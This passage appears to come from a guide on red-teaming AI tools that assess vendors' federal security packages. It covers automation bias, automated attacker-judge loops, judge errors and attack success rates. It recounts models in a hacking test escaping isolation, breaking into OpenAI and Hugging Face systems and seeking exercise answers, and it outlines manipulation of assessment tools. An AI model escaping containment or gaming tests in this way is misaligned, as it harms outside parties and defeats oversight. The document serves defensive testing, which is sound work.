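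The team should trace the citations even for correct findings. A tool may draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that a cloud service normally encrypts its storage, and present it as something the vendor documented. The same finding could then appear in the assessment of a vendor that has turned encryption off.

### Deference to assurances

Vendors often believe that a control works when it doesn't. If the tool accepts a vendor's statement without checking it against the other evidence, the result is a false pass, even though no one lied. This harms the agency and also vendors who are candid about their weaknesses, because they get worse findings than vendors who haven't noticed theirs.

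*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured this kind of deference in language models that audit code, using 916 pairs of C or C++ functions. Each pair contained a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The models received notes from a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others incorrectly listed a missing safety check as present or an existing check as missing. The models could have detected either error by reading the code.

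False assurances did much more damage than false warnings. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. They often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it, while assurances gave it no reason to search.

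These were isolated functions with notes from a software tool, so the percentages don't transfer to vendors' documents. The asymmetry is still worrying, because a vendor's package consists largely of assurances. Testers can adapt the design by preparing three versions of the evidence for an unmet control. The first has no statement about whether the control works, the second includes an admission that it doesn't, and the third includes a confident assertion that it does. All three include the same configuration files, which contradict the assertion. If the tool produces "met" findings only for the third version, it is giving the vendor's assertion more weight than the configuration files.

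Liu and Gao tested instructions telling the tool to treat assurances as claims that need checking. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points in their first tests, but the improvement did not replicate on new data. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs for one model. For another, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

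Checklists can make the problem worse. In a preliminary experiment on 30 pairs, the model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and 11 with them. When the notes were formatted as a checklist, that number fell to 5 or 6, because the model tended to call a function safe once it had worked through the list. Assessment tools also work through a list of controls, so testers should include flaws that are clear in the evidence but don't match the wording of any listed item.

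Adding another AI model to review the findings may not help. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested AI auditors on work that had passed through a chain of other agents. When an earlier agent had falsely reported a defect in sound work, the auditor also reported one in 34.6 percent of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini and 74.7 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. When the earlier agents had reported no defects in sound work, the auditors reported none in any of 7,996 cases. Because the work was sound, this result doesn't prove that the auditors would miss a real flaw, but it does suggest that they follow the earlier agents' judgments. A team testing an AI reviewer needs to include seeded defects that the first model has already failed to flag.

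The wording of the test prompt also matters. In an earlier run of the same study, the prompt stated that somebody had introduced a defect, and the auditors accepted this false premise in 62.3 and 83.3 percent of the sound cases where earlier agents had been silent. Testers should therefore use the tool's normal prompt and avoid hinting that a package contains a planted flaw.

### Polished packages and familiar technology

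According to Carroll, officials judge packages partly by appearance and have incentives to favor familiar technology. A language model may be biased in the same ways, especially if its retrieval store contains mostly old packages. Small companies without compliance writers would then get more "unmet" findings, and government users would wait longer for their products. The agency would also be more likely to accept a faulty system from a company that writes well.

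The test uses paired packages that present the same facts differently. For each of 40 controls, the team prepares a plain version of the evidence, with uneven formatting and clumsy sentences, and a polished version, with consistent headings and a confident summary. Someone who didn't write them confirms that both contain the same relevant facts. Half the controls are met and half are unmet. The tool assesses each version three times, and the team records the majority finding to reduce the effect of random variation.

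Suppose the tool gives the polished and plain versions the same finding in 28 pairs and different findings in 12. In 10 of those 12, the polished version gets "met" and the plain version gets "unmet". The 28 matching pairs don't show which style gets better findings. If style made no difference, each of the other 12 would be equally likely to favor either version.

A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven. Twelve coin tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences. Of these, 1 has no tails, 12 have one tail, and 66 have two, for a total of 79. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in favor of the plain versions gives a two-sided p of 158 / 4,096, or about 0.04. Chance alone would seldom produce such a result, but the evidence is not overwhelming. With 9 of 12 instead of 10, p would be about 0.15.

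The size of the effect matters more to vendors than the p-value. The polished versions got eight more "met" findings than the plain ones, a difference of 20 percentage points over 40 pairs. The team should also check the 10 pairs whose findings differed against the answer key, because they may show two errors that need separate fixes. Where the control is unmet, polish led to a false pass, and where it is met, plain writing led to a false alarm.

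The effect of familiarity is harder to isolate because changing the technology also changes the facts of the case. The team can choose two systems that specialists agree satisfy a control equally well, such as a conventional server that administrators patch each month and containers that the vendor rebuilds from patched software. If the tool repeatedly requests server documents from the container vendor that don't apply, it is repeating a mistake that Carroll attributes to human assessors, who routinely demand physical hardware records for cloud systems.

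### Different answers on repeated runs

If a tool's findings vary, two vendors with equally good evidence can get different results, and neither can find out why. The official also has trouble defending a decision that might have been different on another day.

Testers run the same package several times and count the controls whose findings change. *ReCon* repeated 98 of its runs, each covering 93 controls, to check consistency at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word. Liu and Gao note that outputs can vary even at that setting, so the test is still needed when a supplier states that the temperature is 0.

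Five runs detect only fairly large variation. If a tool has a one-in-five chance of returning "met" for a particular unmet control, all five runs will agree about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For high-impact controls, 20 runs would reduce the chance that all runs agree to about 1 percent.

Repeating an identical file also doesn't test for the sensitivity to wording that Voicu found. Her model was sensitive to wording even though its three runs and a human expert agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.924. Testers should reword some of the evidence without changing its meaning, and treat changed findings as the same kind of fault. A consistent tool can also be inaccurate, because it can pass the same broken control every time.

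### Floods of false alarms

False alarms waste vendors' time and money, delay software for the people who need it, and can make reviewers less careful. Suppose the tool correctly reports 24 of the 30 unmet controls but also reports 27 of the 270 met controls as unmet. The assessor must then investigate 51 findings, more than half of them wrong, and may start to dismiss the real ones.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines this tendency in models that judge whether code meets a written requirement. These models can reject correct code because they infer constraints that aren't in the requirement, speculate about failures without evidence, or treat stylistic "best practices" as mandatory. An assessment tool might similarly report a control as unmet because the vendor uses passphrases instead of passwords with special characters, even if the control permits either.

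To test for false alarms, the team uses packages in which specialists have confirmed that every control is met. Some should have unusual but sound designs, since a tool that has learned what packages normally look like is most likely to flag those by mistake. The team records the reason for each false alarm because many may share one cause and need only one repair.

Developers may reduce false alarms by limiting what the tool reports, but this can hide real faults. Muth and Margraf limited their agent to three sets of requirements per component, after an auditor advised that more would add work without adding much security. They also point out that the rest of the assessment will omit any server missing from the initial inventory. A team that tests such a limit should therefore rerun the seeded defects as well as the clean packages.

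### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

A human assessor is supposed to catch the remaining errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this safeguard weaker than it appears.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Microsoft's trial of its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI help, 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but not its verdicts.

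The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created one in each queue by giving a malicious email a false verdict of "not malicious" and a plausible reason taken from a harmless email. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the threat 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the control group.

As Bono emphasizes in the abstract, analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. They were much less careful with its wrong "not malicious" verdicts, which resemble a false pass. Some of the difference may come from the order of the emails. The control group saw them in random order, while the agent's users reached the planted threat after the flagged emails, among 19 harmless ones. The agent also helped analysts recognize harmless emails. Its users correctly cleared 86 percent of them, compared with 65 percent for the control group.

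Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with it. If an agency applied that reasoning to an assessment tool, nobody would check the tool's "met" findings. The agency could instead hide the tool's verdict for a sample of those findings and have assessors judge the evidence for themselves.

Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent, while those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9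 percent. The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but even experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

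Some evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their usual work found weaker bias or none. Bono's participants, however, were professional analysts doing their ordinary work, and their pay depended partly on accuracy.

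The design of the review page may matter as much as the reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If an assessor can accept a "met" finding with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, the page makes false passes more likely. Testers should therefore use the real page, not a spreadsheet of findings.

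Warnings can help reviewers judge AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a colored rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For a security assessment tool, such a rating would help only if the other models didn't make the same errors as the tool. If all three also accepted a vendor's assurance, a false pass would get a green rating.

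### Asking for the reviewer's view first

An assessor who judges the evidence before receiving advice might be harder to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education in this order. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

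Across all trials, including those with correct advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicts 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but judging by the trial counts, this figure appears to include people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch.

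Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. An agency that tells assessors its tool has passed a red team exercise may therefore reduce the scrutiny the tool still needs. Kahn and colleagues also note that their experiment couldn't measure omissions, in which people fail to act because a system raises no alert. Many false passes would cause that kind of error, because the assessor moves on to the next control.

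Pathologists showed a similarly low rate of switching in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above 25 percent, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, which again include cases where the advice was right, they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice 38 times, or about 7 percent, and corrected their own mistake 29 times. Time pressure did not make them switch to wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

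Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so these low rates don't prove that giving a view first is better. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. They scored 75 percent without AI, 85 percent when they saw its analysis first and 82 percent when they saw it after giving their own. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and on final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

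The trial had no planted errors, so it shows how going before or after the AI affects clinicians' use of mostly good advice. The procedure also had a fault, because clinicians who went first typed their diagnoses into the AI system, which then tended to repeat them. All three of a clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An agency that wants two independent opinions should record the assessor's finding somewhere the tool can't read it.

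### A trial with the agency's own assessors

No experiment described here used authorization packages, so an agency needs to run its own trial. For example, 12 assessors could each review three sets of 30 controls. They would review one set without the tool, one with the tool's findings visible from the start, and one recording their own findings before seeing the tool's. The sets would rotate so that each appears equally often under each arrangement.

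Ten controls in each set are unmet, and the tool reports five of those as met. If the tool hasn't made enough real mistakes, the team can create more as Bono did, by changing a correct "unmet" to "met" and attaching a plausible reason from a similar control. Each arrangement gives the assessors 60 chances to catch a false pass. The team also counts the correct findings that assessors wrongly overturn and records how long the assessors take.

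The assessors should use the tool on ordinary packages for a few weeks before the test. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A trial on the first day, while assessors are still suspicious of the tool, would probably overstate how many errors they will catch later.

### How many false passes remain

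For the hypothetical package, let U be the number of unmet controls, d the share of those that the tool reports as unmet, and r the share of the tool's false passes that reviewers catch. If reviewers do not change the correct "unmet" findings, the final report contains U × (1 − d) × (1 − r) false passes.

| Arrangement | False passes before review | Caught by reviewers | False passes in the report |
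|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 6 | – | 6 |
| Tool, with reviewers who catch a third | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Tool, with reliance halving the catch rate | 6 | 1 | 5 |

These figures use U = 30 and d = 0.8. In Bono's trial, the catch rate fell by about a third rather than a half, which would leave an average of 4.7 false passes.

The agency has to measure the assessor's catch rate on cases in which the tool is wrong. An assessor who finds 60 percent of all unmet controls may find far fewer of the six that the tool missed, because the same evidence can mislead both. Multiplying separately measured miss rates for the tool and the assessor would therefore make the combination look safer than it is.

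Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they catch one false pass but wrongly pass 2 of the 24 controls that the tool correctly reported as unmet, the report contains seven false passes, one more than it would without review.

### Comparison with unaided assessors

Carroll accepts that AI brings automation bias and accuracy problems but argues that checklist reviews by assessors without technical depth already have similar weaknesses. She is arguing for AI agents that attack government systems, but her point applies equally to tools that assess packages.

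If the tool and a reviewer who relies on it leave five false passes, assessors working alone would have to find 25 of the 30 unmet controls to do as well. If they find only 18, they miss 12, and the tool is a large improvement even with inattentive reviewers. Carroll's account of checklist reviews makes a low detection rate plausible, but it is based on practitioners' experience and gives no measured miss rate.

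A fair comparison would randomly split the agency's ordinary assessors into two groups and give both the same packages with the same seeded defects. One group would use the agency's current checklists and have the usual time, which is one to two weeks in Carroll's example. The other would use the tool and have only the time the agency expects to allow once the tool is in service. Specialists with ample time would prepare the answer key, but they shouldn't be the comparison group because most packages never get that level of attention.

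The groups could average the same number of false passes and still present different risks. Suppose ten vendors' systems have the same flaw. Ten assessors with different habits might each have an even chance of missing it, so about five of the systems would pass with the flaw. A tool that also misses half of all flaws might miss this one every time, and an adversary who learned of it could then attack all ten systems. The agency should therefore record the number of packages in which each seeded defect was missed, as well as the average number of defects missed per package.

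## Choosing testers: people, AI agents or both

To test an assessment tool, a team has to know how attackers manipulate language models, what evidence assessors accept, and which faults would harm the system's users. Few people know all of this. Carroll describes a shortage of staff who have deep technical skills and also know the mission and the Risk Management Framework well, and adds that skilled hackers rarely specialize in authorization.

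Testers without experience in AI security may give up on a hidden instruction if its first wording fails. Testers who have never worked on an authorization may not think to write a test in which a vendor claims to inherit a control that the hosting platform leaves to its customers. Testers who don't know the mission can't tell that an hour's outage matters little for a training database but a great deal for a system that dispatches ambulances.

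Knowledge of the mission is the easiest of these to leave out. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should work with the people affected to establish what matters in a particular setting before they start red teaming. Few teams seem to do so. *Organization Matters*, a 2025 interview study of 15 red teamers, found that they rarely consulted users. An agency can bring in a working assessor and someone from the program that will use the software.

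Testers also need more expertise as tools improve because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, a more capable model's outputs take more knowledge to judge. For example, once a tool catches every missing document, it may take a specialist to notice that it has misread an encryption setting.

### In-house teams, outside experts and the public

| Testers | Cost | Coverage | Independence | Access to sensitive data |
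|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Mostly salaries | Strong on the agency's own process, but the team may share its assumptions | Weak if the team reports to the office that wants the tool | Can work with real packages |
| Outside experts | Fees, contracts and sometimes clearances | Strong in skills the agency lacks | Good if the agency hires them, weaker if the tool's supplier does | Limited by contract and clearance |
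| Public challenge | Prizes, a platform and staff to run it | Many ideas, but effort goes where participants choose | Good, though participants have their own motives | Invented packages only |
| Automated agents | Computing, plus people to set goals and check results | Thousands of variations on a defined goal | Depends on who built and configured them | Data may go to the model's provider |

Public challenges can produce many attacks cheaply. Dziemian and colleagues' competition had a $40,000 prize pool and yielded 8,648 successful attacks, which is less than $5 in prizes per attack, excluding platform and staff costs. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a challenge is partly a way to find such people. The organizers gave the full set of attacks to CAISI, and a federal agency could ask CAISI for help before paying for its own challenge.

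Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known attack can speed up its misuse, so the winning files need the same protection as the red team's own.

Outside testers reduce conflicts of interest but can bring their own. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access to a model may give testers an advantage in research or business. A consulting firm that tests an assessment tool could profit by advising vendors on how to get past it. The agency can bar the firm from such work for a period, and should hire the firm directly rather than let the tool's supplier do so.

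### How OpenAI selects testers and gives them access

OpenAI starts by asking what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause the harm. Its own staff set the first priorities because they know the system, and outside experts then refine them. OpenAI chooses experts to suit the product. For GPT-4, it gave priority to fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. Ahmad and colleagues describe a company testing its own products, so their paper is a guide to practice and not evidence that the method finds most flaws.

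The version that testers receive affects what they can learn. Testing a model without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the results may be obsolete by release. Testing a nearly finished version shows whether the safeguards work. The released product also includes monitoring and enforcement, but by then users are exposed to its faults. An agency usually can't change the underlying model, so its testers should spend most of their time on the finished tool, before anyone relies on the tool's findings.

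OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, and asks them to test for specific threats when it wants comparable results. Testers record each input and output, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for that rating. OpenAI has used a model to generate many more prompts from some of the testers' own, creating tests it can repeat cheaply.

### How automated red teaming works

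Automated red teaming adds feedback to this process. For the exposed administrator account, it would work as follows:

1. An attacker model receives the goal (a finding of "met"), the parts of the package it may change, and the results of earlier attempts. It proposes several new versions.
2. The target, here the assessment tool, processes a package containing each version.
3. A judge scores the results. The judge may be an ordinary program or another language model.
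4. A controlling program keeps the most promising versions and returns them to the attacker model with their scores. The loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

In Nasr and colleagues' search, the attacker model proposed eight versions of an attack at a time. Another model rated each from 1 to 10, because a pass/fail result wouldn't show which failed attempt had come closest to working. The search could query the target up to 800 times but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

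OpenAI went further and trained a model specifically to attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play, in which the attacker earns a reward for causing a failure and the target models earn one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the targets improve, the attacker has to find stronger attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so an agency would have to rely on a supplier's results or use a weaker attacker.

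### What automation finds and what people find

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts on 30 security challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked by hand. Some of this gap may reflect skill or persistence, because users chose their own methods and the researchers classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated. On some creative challenges, successful manual users were about five times faster.

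Nasr and colleagues compared people with their automated search on the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison favors the people as a group, since up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search had one run. The researchers noticed no entirely new strategy among the automated attacks.

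In July 2026, by contrast, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios in a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13 percent for people. An early version also discovered a new class of attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning, so it is no longer safe to assume that automation only repeats known attacks. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and had trained GPT-Red against its own models, so its lead over people might be smaller against another company's models.

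In all these experiments, someone had already defined the goal, so the results don't show whether an agent would realize that a false claim of inheritance matters, or that assessors at a particular agency never open the appendix. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites studies in which automation widened coverage but lacked the context needed to identify real harms. It proposes dividing tasks among AI, people with AI help, and people alone. Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automation but avoided the available tools. That was in 2025, so some of their distrust may be out of date.

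For the 300-control package, people could write one attack for each of the 32 combinations of high-impact control and attack type. An agent could then produce 100 variations of each. That would make 3,200 files, compared with the 160 in the scope sheet, but they would still represent mostly 32 ideas. People would examine the successes and look for ideas the agent had missed.

### Errors by the judge

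If a language model judges whether attacks succeed, its mistakes affect the measured attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with 6,642 human labels on outputs from attacks meant to elicit harmful content. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin toss.

The sample included only outputs that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The judges would presumably do better on a full set of outputs. The study also used fairly small models. Its finding about repeated attempts is more broadly relevant. An attack that produces more outputs gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless one for a success. One attack, which tried many variations and kept those a judge rated most harmful, appeared to be the most successful on one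 model but had the lowest success rate after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

Even fairly accurate judges can err in opposite directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, a judge's verdicts matched people's on 90.8 percent of 500 responses. It overstated the danger, wrongly flagging 43 safe responses and missing 3 unsafe ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge's verdicts matched people's on 86.7 percent of 270 responses, but it understated the danger, wrongly flagging 10 safe responses and missing 26 unsafe ones. An agency therefore has to check a sample of both the successes and the failures its own judge reports.

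An ordinary program that compares the tool's findings with the answer key avoids these errors, but an automated attacker can make the answer key wrong by removing the defect. For example, it might rewrite the configuration file for the exposed account so that the login page really is closed. The tool would correctly return "met", but the program would wrongly record a false pass. The team can prevent this by locking the files that contain the defect or by having a person confirm that the defect is still present in every successful package.

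### When attacker, judge and target share a model

Suppose the attacker, the judge and the assessment tool all run on a model that treats a signed policy as proof that staff follow it. The attacker is unlikely to try submitting a policy in place of evidence, because the model doesn't classify this as a trick. If the attacker does so by accident, the judge will probably accept the tool's finding of "met" as correct. The test would then report no false pass, although the tool makes this error with every vendor.

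Using models from different developers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. One judge was right 54 percent of the time overall, but only 17 percent of the time on outputs that all the other judges had misjudged. A panel of judges would not have corrected those errors.

None of these studies directly compares a test that uses one model with a test that uses several. Sharing a model can also help the attacker. OpenAI has trained automated attackers from its frontier models, so the attackers improve as the models do. GPT-Red's record against GPT models suggests that an attacker from the same developer can be very effective when success is an action that software can verify. A judge that applies the same standard of evidence as the target is a greater danger than an attacker that shares the target's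 model. An agency that can replace only one of the attacker, target and judge should replace the judge, preferably with a program that compares findings with known answers.

### Carroll's proposals for federal AI red teams

Carroll wants agencies to use AI agents much more widely, to attack both systems awaiting authorization and those already in use. Under her proposal, once a system meets its critical controls, officials would stop working through the remaining ones as a checklist. AI red teams would instead attack the system continuously and without warning, from development through operation. Programs would pay for this from a fixed percentage of their budgets or a separate line in their cost estimates, and compliance staff would retrain to supervise the agents.

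She also proposes experimenting with "reciprocity agents". Reciprocity means reusing another organization's security assessment. Staff now have to request access to separate databases and copy the results by hand. A reciprocity agent would monitor these databases and pass new reports to each system's AI red team. If someone found a flaw in a cloud service, the red team could check whether the flaw endangered its own system or existing protections already blocked it.

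Carroll worries most that such an agent would become a valuable target because it would collect information about weaknesses across the government. Her other concerns are automation bias, "cognitive off-loading" (people leaving their thinking to the machine) and inaccurate output. She wants a joint task force from the military, the intelligence agencies and the rest of the federal government to oversee the agents. Safeguards could include disguising the names of systems and units, and having people check data before it leaves.

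She also calls for regular red teaming of the reciprocity agent to make sure nobody can manipulate it into leaking weaknesses or turn it against government systems. Agencies would first try the agent on low-impact, unclassified systems and would never use it for nuclear command and control.

These are policy proposals, and Carroll reports no trial of either kind of agent. The technology for the first kind is developing quickly. *SoK* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that AI agents can now find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. A security firm confirmed 96 percent of the findings of one commercial agent, Aikido Attack. That figure is the agent's precision and doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the agent missed.

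### An AI red team is also an assessment tool

An AI red team becomes an assessment tool itself once its report reaches the authorizing official, and a vulnerability it misses can have the same effect as a false pass. The same applies to agents that test an assessment tool, if their report helps an official decide whether to allow the tool's use.

Vendors may also be able to attack the agents. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source tools for automated attacks. With 10 of them, someone who controlled the system under test could take over the computer of the person running the tool. A vendor controls its own system, so a dishonest vendor might use such an attack to steal the findings or alter the report.

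An agency can validate an AI red team as it would any assessment tool, by testing it on copies of a system with planted vulnerabilities, clean copies and misleading ones. If another AI model scores the test, the agency has to validate that model too, then any model used to validate it, and so on. The agency can reasonably end this chain by using a test whose answers people know without asking a model. The people who planted the vulnerabilities know where each one is, and a short program that a person can check in an afternoon can compare the AI's report with their list.

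To catch flaws that nobody thought to plant, human testers should also examine a random sample of the systems that the agent reported as clean. If they examine 50 and find no serious flaw, about 6 percent of all the systems reported as clean could still have one, even if the testers miss nothing. At some point, the remaining doubt no longer justifies further checking. The authorizing official must then decide whether to accept that doubt, as with any other risk.

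These checks also partly address the objection that Carroll would have compliance staff supervise highly technical work by agents, even though she says many of those staff lack technical depth. Staff can compare a report with a list of planted flaws without that depth. They would still need it to plant realistic flaws and investigate unexpected findings, and Carroll accepts that some staff will have to have it.

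### Containing agents during a test

An incident in July 2026 showed how a test can harm people outside it. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities on difficult exercises, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack either company. They were mainly looking for answers to the exercises.

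OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct but had not applied them to this test. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Instead, the alert that led to the discovery reached its security team eight days after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

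The incident strengthens the case for testing with AI agents, because attackers may soon have similar ones. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, warned that companies unable to respond to AI-driven threats at machine speed shouldn't sell to the government, MeriTalk reported. But an agency that tests with such agents could cause another incident, and its test environment may hold details of vendors' unfixed weaknesses.

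Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the environment assuming the model will behave maliciously. For an assessment tool, that means running the agents on isolated machines, with temporary credentials that work nowhere else. Shared services inside the isolated area need the same scrutiny, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through one. The answer key should be on a separate system, since an agent that finds it could report flaws it never discovered. The instructions should make "no successful attack found" an acceptable result, so an agent facing an impossible task has a legitimate way to stop.

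Someone outside the test also has to watch the agents and have the authority to stop them. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agency shouldn't run the agents overnight unless someone is available to respond.

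## Reading the results

A red team's main figure is usually the attack success rate. An agency might use it to choose between two suppliers' tools, check whether a fix worked, or judge how much risk remains. Each use involves predicting how a tool will handle other people's future attacks from how it handled the testers' attacks, and a percentage alone is a weak basis for that.

### What an attack success rate measures

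In the test of the exposed administrator account, the success rate depends on what the team counts. The team ran each of the five planted comments three times. One comment got a false pass every time, and another did so once. The success rate is therefore 27 percent if the team counts runs (4 of 15), 40 percent if it counts comments (2 of 5) and 100 percent if it counts controls (1 of 1).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that published studies mix such counts. Their examples are jailbreaks, attempts to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. They point out that an attack success rate usually measures the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Researchers can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts per goal.

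Chouldechova and colleagues treat the measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates future patients' chance of survival. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as success, which goals an attacker might have, and what the attacker knows and can do. For example, a test can estimate the chance that a vendor without inside knowledge gets a false pass on a randomly chosen high-impact control within ten submissions, but not "the tool's vulnerability", which leaves all three unspecified.

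### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say a comparison between two tests is sound only if both measure the same kind of probability and each does so accurately. In practice, the goals, number of attempts, attacker's strength and judge all have to match.

The number of attempts is the easiest factor to overlook. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined reported success rates of 89 percent for its new jailbreak and 31 percent for an older one on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. The new method sampled 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising to the judge, while the older method refined its attack over 500 steps but submitted only one answer. A request that works one time in 100 has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent a smaller Llama 2 model plain requests with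 no jailbreak, 50 times each and with a setting that made its answers highly random, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88 percent on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60 percent.

It is easy to make the same mistake with current figures. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5 percent of attempts, while Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.3 percent success rate against Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts. A rate of 8.5 percent per attempt would compound to about 74 percent over 15 independent attempts, so the newer model's improvement is probably much larger than the nearly fourfold difference between the published figures. The tests also used different scenarios, so we can't calculate the size of the improvement from these results.

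Mismatched goals are harder to spot because finding them requires reading the test material. One study reported success rates above 80 percent for jailbreaks that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for help with prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The high rates therefore don't show that the models often did what the policy forbids. A team testing an assessment tool makes a similar mistake if it seeds a defect that specialists would accept as adequate evidence. A finding of "met" is then correct, and the team shouldn't count it as a false pass.

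Attacker strength can change the result even on the same model, as when CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate from 11 to 81 percent. To compare two tools fairly, testers need the same time, access and feedback for each. If the team developed its test files against one tool, sending the same files to both will make the other look safer than it is. Similarly, testing a tool before and after a repair can overstate the improvement if the developer has seen the files.

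The judge's effect is easy to calculate. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will average

t × a + f × (1 − a).

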